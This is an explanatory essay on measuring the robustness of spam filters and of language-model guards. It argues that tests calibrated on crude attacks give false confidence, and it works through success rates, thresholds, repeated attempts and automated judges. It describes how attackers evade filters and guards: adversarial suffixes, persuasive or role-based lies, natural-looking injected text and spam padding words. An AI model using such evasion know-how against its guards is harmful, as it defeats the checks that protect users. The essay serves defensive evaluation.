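# Why defences calibrated on crude attacks give false confidence

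## What does a robustness test measure, and when is an attack crude?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The first targets included spam filters that learn from past mail which words and other features go with junk. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of the field, traces published attacks on these filters back to 2004. Attacks on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, followed about a decade later, when researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could switch the label. The newest targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and often add a guard, a separate filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs.

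Developers normally judge a defence by a robustness test, in which they run a set of attacks against it and count how many succeed. An accurate count can still mislead, because it depends heavily on which attacks they chose.

### From input to decision

Most of these defences either score an input or transform it. A scoring defence rates how suspicious the input looks and blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers place a detector before or after a language model and replace whatever it flags with a stock refusal. A transforming defence changes the input before the main model processes it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had a second model paraphrase each request, hoping that this would disrupt malicious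 strings but leave honest questions intact. In either design, the main model may still refuse inputs that reach it.

Suppose testers send 200 attacks and 10,000 legitimate messages through a scoring filter and get these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate messages | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags, here 1%. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It can't be calculated from the table alone, because an attack that gets past the filter may still fail. If the filter passes its inputs to a chatbot that refuses 8 of the 20 attacks it receives, 12 of the original 200 succeed, and the attack success rate is 6%.

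Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest messages. A filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate and is useless, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

Calibration means choosing a defence's threshold, training data or settings by its performance on sample attacks, usually along with some legitimate inputs to show how often it flags them wrongly. The choice of sample matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues built a filter on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model (gibberish scores high). They set the threshold at the highest value found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that only stranger text would trigger it. The filter flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, a rate they called untenable. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language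 Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) instead sets a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text pass. The two filters compute perplexity differently, so the comparison is loose, but their nominal false-positive rates differ by a factor of about 100.

### What counts as a success

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets and who decides whether a try worked, but the rate alone doesn't show either.

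*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. (A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse.) One method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%, but the first drew 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, while the second drew only one. If one try works only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a Llama 2 model from 2023 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses very random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

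Attacks on newer models also succeed more often when the attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from the test document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material a model reads divert it from its user's task. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% by then. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure of 78.6% suggests that some attack goals are much harder to reach than others, which a single average conceals.

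The other decision is easy for a spam filter (the message reached the inbox or it didn't) and for an image classifier (the label is wrong or it isn't). For a language model somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful, and since reading is slow, that somebody is now usually another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of its mistakes:

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises) × (true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts as successes) × (1 − true rate)

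Two models with the same true rate of 50% can have reported rates of 60% and 46%, even if the judge is right 80% of the time on both. This happens when the judge's errors raise the rate for one model and lower it for the other.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged too many harmless ones, while general chat models used as judges recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), using 6,642 human-checked labels, found that judges often performed close to chance and that many attacks earned part of their score by confusing the judge. Its sample contains only answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, so it leans towards disputed cases. The near-chance figure therefore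 probably overstates how badly judges do on everyday material, although disputed cases still decide whether a new attack or defence looks impressive.

### Crude is not the same as cheap

A crude attack is a malicious input with a surface feature that the defence can use to detect it, while a natural-looking attack has surface features that resemble those of legitimate inputs. Whether an attack is crude therefore depends on what the defence measures. For example, a string of gibberish is crude against a perplexity filter but not against a filter that only searches for forbidden words.

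Whether an attack is crude does not depend on how much effort it takes. The clearest example is the adversarial suffix, a machine-optimised string, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to a request to make a model comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) brought it to wide attention. Nasr and colleagues put the search for a suffix of only 20 tokens (word fragments) at 500 rounds of 512 queries each. Jain and colleagues allowed 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models, and estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Yet at most 1% of the suffixes got past their filter on the five small models they tried.

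Lying to a model, on the other hand, requires no special resources. In November 2025, Anthropic described how intruders had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign. They told Claude that it was an employee of a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. A real security tester might type much the same thing. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had already reported success rates above 92% within ten tries in laboratory tests, using everyday persuasive language on GPT-4 and two other models of the time, all long since superseded.

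Attacks that take little effort can also be crude, like spam in capital letters. With more effort, an attacker can make an attack look natural. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search in which a language model repeatedly proposed and revised attack texts, and many of the texts that got past the detectors had nothing obviously harmful about them. One resembled a routine office policy notice. The detectors could not have flagged such texts without flagging many more legitimate ones. Natural-looking attacks pose this practical problem in general, because legitimate inputs fall on both sides of any threshold.

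An attack can take a lot of computation and still be poorly disguised, so a test that used half a million model evaluations may be less severe than it sounds. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that automated attacks on language models typically produced gibberish, while people succeeded with social engineering and long conversations. A tester using standard tools could therefore spend a large computing budget and still end up with crude attacks. The office notice shows that automated search is no longer confined to gibberish, so this was a limitation of the tools at the time.

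### What the attacker may do, know and spend

A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without a threat model is hardly scientific, because it would be either impossible or trivial to refute. For images, the usual limit on changes is numerical, such as letting each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range. A spammer can reword a message freely as long as it still sells the product. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers studying language models almost always let the attacker type anything.

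Researchers disagree about whether a robustness test should take into account how much computation an attack needs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image defences, argues that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds rather than one. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider a defence broken if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. Jain and colleagues disagree, at least for language models, because attacks in 2023 needed so much computation that a defence which multiplied the amount had some value. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes listing computing effort separately in the threat model, and Boreiko and colleagues do so, recording fluency and computation separately for each attack. That seems sensible, because a defence that can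 be broken may still demand more effort than a given attacker will make.

A threat model does not specify how testers choose their attacks. A static attack set is a fixed collection chosen without regard to the defence being tested, often a public list of prompts that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat that specific defence. The attacker tries something, looks at the response, changes the attack and tries again. A static set may contain natural-looking attacks, such as saved persuasive requests, and an adaptive attack may be pure gibberish if gibberish gets past the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility". *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Claude models, found that fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost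 stopped working and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

How well an attacker can adapt depends on access, and Nasr and colleagues work with three levels:

- Full access, or "white-box": the attacker has the model's design and internal parameters, and can calculate which small change to an input would move the result most.
- Scores only: the inside stays hidden, but each query returns the numbers behind the decision, so the attacker learns whether the last change made things warmer or colder.
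- Outputs only: the attacker gets the final answer or label and nothing else.

NIST adds "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture without its parameters.

Security engineers usually use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide how much access a test should give the attacker. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. The principle also saves work, because a defence that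 withstands an attacker with full access will withstand one with less, though the reverse does not hold.

Jain and colleagues thought full access was too strong an assumption for attacks on chatbots, because developers keep the parameters secret and anyone who obtained them could simply retrain the model to stop refusing. That is a good reason to withhold the parameters from the attacker, but a weaker reason to assume the attacker doesn't know about a perplexity filter. For image defences, *Obfuscated Gradients* sets a minimum between full access and ignorance of the defence. The attacker should know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries.

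### Average case and worst case

Ordinary accuracy is an average, the share of inputs a system handles correctly when testers draw them at random from the kind it will receive in use. Robustness concerns the worst input an attacker could find, and random sampling is a poor way to find it. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. That may be good enough for accidents, but an attacker doesn't sample at random and needs to find the failure only once.

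For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of robustness like this:

average over (x, y) of [ the maximum, over allowed x′, of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, x′ a version of x that the attacker may substitute under the threat model, f the classifier, and L the size of its error. Ordinary testing leaves out the maximum and scores x as it comes, but both tests keep the outer average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure such as "90% robust accuracy" doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack, or how little it takes to make them fail.

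Testers usually can't compute the maximum because there are too many possible x′, so they use the worst one their attacks found. If the attacks are weak, the error they find is smaller than the true maximum and the defence looks better than it is. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the best result an empirical test can give is a failure to prove the defence broken. How much confidence that result justifies depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

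## How can an easy test set make a weak defence look strong?

The scoring filter in this example is invented, and all its numbers are illustrative. It can do well in a large, accurately counted test and later let through nine in ten attacks, even though nobody has changed it.

### The test result is a weighted average

Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks against the filter and, for simplicity, count every attack that gets past it as a success. Of these attacks, 900 are crude and 100 look natural. The filter catches 99% of the crude attacks, so 9 get through. It catches only 10% of the natural-looking ones, so 90 get through. The testers report 99 successes, an attack success rate of 9.9%.

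In general, if a share wᵢ of the attacks belongs to type i, and attacks of that type succeed at a rate rᵢ, then

measured success rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

which here is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.099. The rates r are facts about the filter, but the shares w are facts about the test set, and the testers chose them. Once attackers switch entirely to natural-looking attacks, the shares become 0 and 1 and the success rate is 90%. Real defences have fallen this far, as Nasr and colleagues found when they replaced fixed attacks with adaptive ones.

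The mix of attacks in the test set can also make the worse of two filters look better. For example, a rival filter might catch 90% of crude attacks and 60% of natural-looking ones. On the same 1,000 attacks it would let through 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 13%, so a developer who goes by the test result would reject it. Once attackers switch to natural-looking attacks, the rival would let through 40%, against 90% for the filter the developer chose. The rival is the better filter when natural-looking attacks make up more than about 15% of the total.

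Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which someone has to define by stating what counts as success, how often each harmful goal comes up and what the attacker may do. They give the example of a medical trial, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The 9.9% is a good estimate only of the danger from attackers who send nine crude attacks for every natural-looking one.

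### Easy samples push the threshold too far out

The filter's catch rates, taken as given so far, depend on where the developer sets the threshold, and crude samples can distort that choice too.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.7. Legitimate inputs average 3.5 and crude attacks average 8. Intermediate attacks, which are toned down but still slightly odd, average 5.

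A developer who has only crude samples might well put the threshold midway between 3.5 and 8, at 5.75. This is a reasonable choice, because when two groups have the same spread, the midpoint minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The filter then catches 99.9% of the crude attacks and blocks fewer than one legitimate input in a thousand. But 5.75 is 1.07 standard deviations above the average score of intermediate attacks, and only about 14% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the filter misses the other 86% of intermediate attacks.

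The developer could instead ignore the attacks and set the threshold by the share of legitimate inputs the filter may block. If that share is 1%, the threshold is 3.5 + 2.33 × 0.7, or about 5.13, and the filter catches about 43% of intermediate attacks.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Crude attacks caught | Intermediate attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 | under 0.01% | 99% | 2.5% |
| 5.75 | 0.07% | 99.9% | 14% |
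| 5.13 | 1% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 4.65 | 5% | over 99.9% | 69% |

Every threshold from 5.13 to 6.37 catches at least 99% of crude attacks and blocks at most 1% of legitimate inputs. But as the threshold rises across that range, the share of intermediate attacks caught drops from 43% to 2.5%. A developer whose test set has no intermediate attacks would see excellent results throughout the range and have almost no reason to prefer one end to the other.

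The problem gets worse as the samples get easier. If the crude attacks averaged 10 instead of 8, the midpoint would rise to 6.75. The filter would then make almost no mistakes on the test but catch only about 0.6% of intermediate attacks.

Lowering the threshold from 5.75 to 5.13 multiplies the false alarms by about 15. On a million legitimate messages a day, that means 10,000 blocked instead of about 650. A developer may reasonably decide that this is too many. But a developer who looks only at crude samples will see detection improve by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and will reject the lower threshold without knowing that it would have tripled the number of intermediate attacks caught.

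Setting the threshold from legitimate inputs alone avoids this problem, but those inputs are also only a sample. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, built a monitor this way for programs that AI agents had written to play games and run simulated services. It learned the normal range of various statistics from 20 ordinary runs of each program and raised an alarm when a later run fell outside that range. In three kinds of task, it missed at most 18% of real failures and gave false alarms on at most 3% of runs in an unchanged environment. But it also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment changed without causing serious harm. The monitor detected change well but did not reliably distinguish seriously harmful changes from other changes.

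### When attacks and honest inputs look alike

Moving the threshold helps only if attacks and legitimate inputs score differently. The best any filter can do provably depends on how far apart the two groups are.

Let a(x) be the probability that an attack takes the form x, and h(x) the probability that a legitimate input does. Let φ(x) be the probability that the filter flags x. For an ordinary filter this is 0 or 1, but the proof also covers filters that decide partly at random. The detection rate is the sum of φ(x)a(x) over all possible inputs, and the false-positive rate is the sum of φ(x)h(x). Subtracting gives

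detection rate − false-positive rate = sum over all x of φ(x) × [a(x) − h(x)]

To make the right-hand side as large as possible, a filter should flag every input for which a(x) is greater than h(x) and leave the rest alone. The sum is then the total amount by which a exceeds h, wherever it does. This amount is the total variation distance between the two groups. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No filter can do better than the best choice of φ, so

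detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

If the distance is zero, the filter flags attacks as often as it flags honest inputs, so it does no better than a coin toss. The bound is tight because the filter described in the proof reaches it. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a mathematical paper on finding hidden patterns in networks, uses an equivalent fact, that the smallest achievable sum of the miss and false alarm rates is 1 minus the distance.

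For the invented filter, the distance between legitimate inputs and attacks is 0.999 for crude attacks and 0.72 for intermediate ones. With 1% false positives, the bound on the filter's catch rate for intermediate attacks is therefore 73%, but it actually catches 43%. A filter reaches the bound only at one threshold, here 4.25, where it would block 14% of legitimate inputs. If attackers tone their inputs down until the average score is 3.6, the distance falls below 0.06. At 1% false positives, no rule based on the score can then catch more than 7% of these attacks, and the threshold of 5.13 catches about 1.5%.

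*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the bound to software meant to detect AI-written essays. Suppose a university limits every student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, and suppose one student's writing lies within 0.05 of the AI's. The software can then catch at most 0.01 + 0.05, or 6%, of the AI-written essays.

Garland also works out which students would be wrongly flagged if the university wanted to catch more AI-written essays. If 10% of students write within 0.05 of the AI's style, software that catches 80% of AI-written essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' honest work. That is 7.5% of all students, or about 750 in a university of 10,000. These figures are illustrative too, but the same should happen with a guard on a chatbot. The legitimate inputs it blocks will come mostly from people whose honest requests resemble attacks,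 such as security professionals, and a false-positive rate measured on everyday messages will barely reflect these errors.

In practice, nobody knows the distance exactly. If a detector has accuracy A on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate inputs, the distance between the two groups is at least 2A − 1. But low accuracy doesn't prove that the distance is small, as Garland points out. The two groups may be alike, or the detector may just be poor.

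The distance also depends on what the filter measures. A filter that reduces a long text to one score discards most of what might distinguish an attack, and a different measure may show a large gap where that score shows none. Cao and colleagues found this problem in the checks that AI agents wrote for their own programs. In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks missed 52% of the failures, and no threshold made them a usable alarm. The records of each run contained the necessary information, but the checks didn't use it. When Cao and colleagues added checks on 32 further statistics, most of the misses disappeared, even if they picked the statistics at random.

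These failures were accidental, and an attacker can try to disguise the new statistics too. Still, the result is a reason not to read the bound as proof that natural-looking attacks are undetectable, since the bound applies only to a given set of measurements. It is hardest to get around when an honest person and an attacker would type the same words, because then no measurement of the text can separate them. The defender would need other evidence, such as who is asking. Garland similarly advises universities to look at drafts or hold an oral exam instead of judging a single finished text.

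### What zero successes can establish

Testers sometimes run a few hundred attacks and see none succeed. How reassuring is that?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5%, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 attempts without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%.

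This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications. They gave it as valid for more than 30 patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the evidence on the harms of treatments, also tells readers to check how thorough the search for harm was. For example, a record of zero liver damage means very little if nobody tested the patients' livers.

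The 1% limit likewise holds only for attacks drawn the way the test drew them. Suppose 1% of the attacks in the testers' pool are of a type that always succeeds. The chance that 300 random draws include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So testers can miss even a completely undefended weakness if few attacks in the pool use it, and they will miss it if none do, however many attacks they draw.

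Three hundred attempts may also amount to far fewer independent ones. If they are variations on ten templates, and all variations on a template succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made ten attempts. Solving the equation for n = 10 gives a limit of 26%.

VentureBeat reported that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate there below 1.5%. But single attempts on the same model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, about twelve times that limit. The result was sound for the coding environment but didn't carry over to the graphical interface.

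The successor Opus 5 did better. According to The Decoder's news report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. A more general test by the security firm Gray Swan found a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. These are large improvements, but the measured rate still depends on which attacks the testers use.

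More failed attempts lower the upper limit on an attack's success rate, but only for attacks of the kind tested. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. By the rule of three, that puts the success rate below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Willison thought that model developers' training against such attacks seemed to be working, but saw "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker, and still advised against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage. That seems right, because the 6,000 failures are strong evidence only about people who attack in the same way.

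### What happens when the attacker tries again

If 300 attacks in a row fail, the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 1%. By the same equation, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Rates that look small in a table therefore grow quickly. If each try has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is

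1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.364 ≈ 64%

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the 2023 model Llama 2 with 50 harmful requests in plain words. With one try per request, an automated judge that rated how specific and convincing each answer was counted no successes. They then drew 100 answers to each request, with the same wording and an ordinary default setting for randomness, and the same judge counted a success for 25 of the 50. Some of those may be the judge's mistakes, since 100 answers give it 100 chances to be wrong. Even so, the test with one try per request gave no sign that repeating the requests would raise the count.

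The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries don't affect one another. Both assumptions often fail, which can make the result too high or too low.

Some requests are much harder to get through than others. Consider three invented models, each with an average success rate of 2% on the first try:

- On one model every request has a 2% chance, and after 50 tries 64% of requests have succeeded.
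- On another, a tenth of the requests have a 20% chance and the rest have none. After 50 tries about 10% have succeeded.
- On the last, 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 tries the figure is still 2%.

A one-try test can't distinguish these models. If the attacker merely repeats the attempt, uneven odds always lower the final success rate, so the simple formula gives the worst case. Measured results fall below it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Equal and independent odds would have given about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

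*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern using jailbreak data from leading models of 2024. Each harmful request on its own followed the formula well, but the average over all requests climbed much more slowly because a few requests had a tiny chance of succeeding on each try. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was an exception. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there were no such requests to slow the average.

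Testers can estimate this unevenness and use it to predict what more attempts would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It follows that after many tries N,

success rate ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

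where C and α depend on the shape of the curve. A small α means that many requests are close to impossible, and extra tries then help only slowly. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of under two percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values belong to the requests and attack they were fitted on, so this method can't look beyond the test set either.

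They also found that one attack on the model GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth. A developer who tests with single attempts could therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

The formula can also err in the opposite direction, by underestimating the chance of success for an attacker who learns from each failure. Suppose the first try has a 2% chance of success and each failure raises the next try's chance by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is then 49%, compared with 18% if each try had a 2% chance. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks. Repetition can also be useless, for example if the attacker resends the same text to a filter that always gives it the same score, or if the service closes the account after a few suspicious messages.

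### Why attackers are not like ordinary drift

Systems that learn from past data get worse as the world changes. Engineers call this drift and have routine remedies for it, such as retraining on recent data. Attackers change their behaviour too, and engineers can mistake this for ordinary drift.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, explained why that doesn't work. Methods for dealing with drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself". When customers start writing about a new product, the mix of legitimate mail shifts for reasons unrelated to the filter, whereas spammers choose words because the filter handles them badly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore modelled spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer.

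In the weighted average, drift changes the shares w without regard to the rates r. It may move them towards attacks that the filter catches easily or towards ones it misses, and over many changes some of this will cancel out. An attacker moves the shares towards whichever type has the highest success rate, as long as the disguise doesn't take too much effort. The expected result is then close to the highest rate, which is 90% for the invented filter, rather than the average of 9.9%.

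In the study by Cao and colleagues, most of the changes came from separate AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results, so these changes weren't designed to evade the checks. In Seaquest, the checks still missed 59% of the failures that the changes caused. An opponent who could read the checks and choose among the changes would pick the ones that the checks would miss.

Retraining has the same problem. If last month's attacks averaged a score of 5, a developer can lower the threshold from 5.75 to 5.13 and expect to catch 43% of them instead of 14%. That would be a fair forecast for next month under drift. But attackers who notice more of their messages failing can tone them down until they average 4.5, and the filter will then catch about 18%.

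## How did spammers get past filters that had learned their habits?

In the early 2000s, the most popular statistical spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that learns how strongly each word indicates spam from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Both the method and the attacks on it are simple enough to work through by hand.

### A filter that adds up words

The filter counts how often each word turns up in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight:

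weight = ln (share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate mail containing it)

The filter gives each word a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate mail. To score a message, the filter adds up the weights of its words, plus a constant that reflects how much of all mail is spam. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message.

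Here are four words with invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 4% | 0.2% | +3.0 |
| claim | 3% | 1% | +1.1 |
| attached | 1% | 5% | −1.6 |
| meeting | 0.5% | 5% | −2.3 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the constant zero, and the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam are more than ten to one. The threshold is then ln 10, or 2.3. A message with "claim" and "prize" scores 4.1, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score drops to 1.8 and the message gets through. Adding "attached" as well lowers the score to 0.2, which is close to even odds.

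The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another. "Meeting" takes 2.3 off the score whatever the rest of the message is about. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch as it is and outweigh it by adding words that lower the score.

### From misspellings to random words

Spammers began by disguising the words that filters associated with spam. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) lists the usual tricks, such as putting spaces inside words, swapping letters for symbols, and using page-layout code so that the filter and the reader see different text. These tricks tend to stop working once the filter has learned from a few examples. Hardly any legitimate message contains "vi@gra", so the misspelling soon becomes a sign of spam. Wittel and Wu saw this as a major advantage for filter developers, because most of the traces these tricks leave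 occur only in spam.

Spammers also padded their messages with random words, though people disagreed about whether this worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that companies' answers seemed to depend on the filters they sold. Companies with other kinds of filter said that padding defeated naive Bayes, and a company with a Bayesian filter said that it didn't. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. Paul Graham, a programmer who had done much to popularise these filters, had argued in 2002 that padding would work only with words that were unusually common in the recipient's own mail, such as friends' names, and spammers had no way of knowing those words.

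Wittel and Wu tested two kinds of padding on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They took one short spam message and made 1,000 variants of it for each setting, adding between 10 and 400 words. In one series the words came from a dictionary, and in the other from a list of common English words. SpamBayes can also answer "unsure", so each variant had three possible results:

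| Words added | Dictionary words: legitimate / unsure / spam | Common words: legitimate / unsure / spam |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / 516 / 484 | 0 / 984 / 16 |
| 100 | 0 / 978 / 22 | 943 / 57 / 0 |
| 200 | 269 / 731 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 400 | 858 / 142 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |

CRM114 missed none of the variants in either series, and the common words even tended to raise its spam scores.

A tester who tried only the attack with 100 dictionary words, and counted only the messages that SpamBayes passed as legitimate, would have reported a success rate of zero. With 100 common words, the rate was 94%. The "unsure" column would have given some warning, since SpamBayes recognised only 22 of the 1,000 dictionary variants as spam. Adding the original message to SpamBayes's training data reduced the number of variants it passed at 100 common words from 943 to 735, but at 200 words it still passed all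 of them.

All the variants in the experiment came from a single message, so there were far fewer independent trials than variants. Graham-Cumming also reports criticism that the test messages had very little header information (the technical lines about a message's sender and route), which most Bayesian filters use heavily. These weaknesses make the experiment weak evidence of how often spammers could have beaten SpamBayes in practice, though it is still good evidence that the choice of words matters.

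### Good words

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied the choice of words on a much larger scale. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression. Both filters add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold, but maximum entropy sets all the weights together so that the totals separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

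Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 10%. That would be intolerable in a real mail service, though they attributed part of it to users mislabelling messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to attack, as one would expect. A lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, so the spammer has to cancel out less of a message's score.

They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any list of words with weights adding up to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through. From the typical weight of the words in each list, they calculated how many words a spammer would need:

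| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Common in ordinary English and rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| By querying the filter, quick method | 59 | 20 |
| By querying the filter, thorough method | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to count against a message than for it. Both filters would have passed a test that used only random words, and the attack would even have seemed to help them.

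An attacker could find words that were common in English but rare in spam without access to the filter or to anybody's private mail. Lowd and Meek did this by comparing word frequencies in public collections, such as news articles and online discussions, with those in a public archive of spam. Graham's objection therefore doesn't apply to a filter that serves many people, since the attacker doesn't need to know the names of anyone's friends, but it still applies to a filter trained on one person's mail. Without access to the filter, an attacker could also pick the wrong collection. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes, at 112 words, but the worst against maximum entropy, at 735.

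Spammers who can test messages against the filter don't have to guess which words will get past it. Lowd and Meek's method finds a message so close to the threshold that a single word can change how the filter classifies it, then uses that message to test other words. The quick version took about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages and the thorough one more than 60,000. They thought even 100,000 would be worth sending to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

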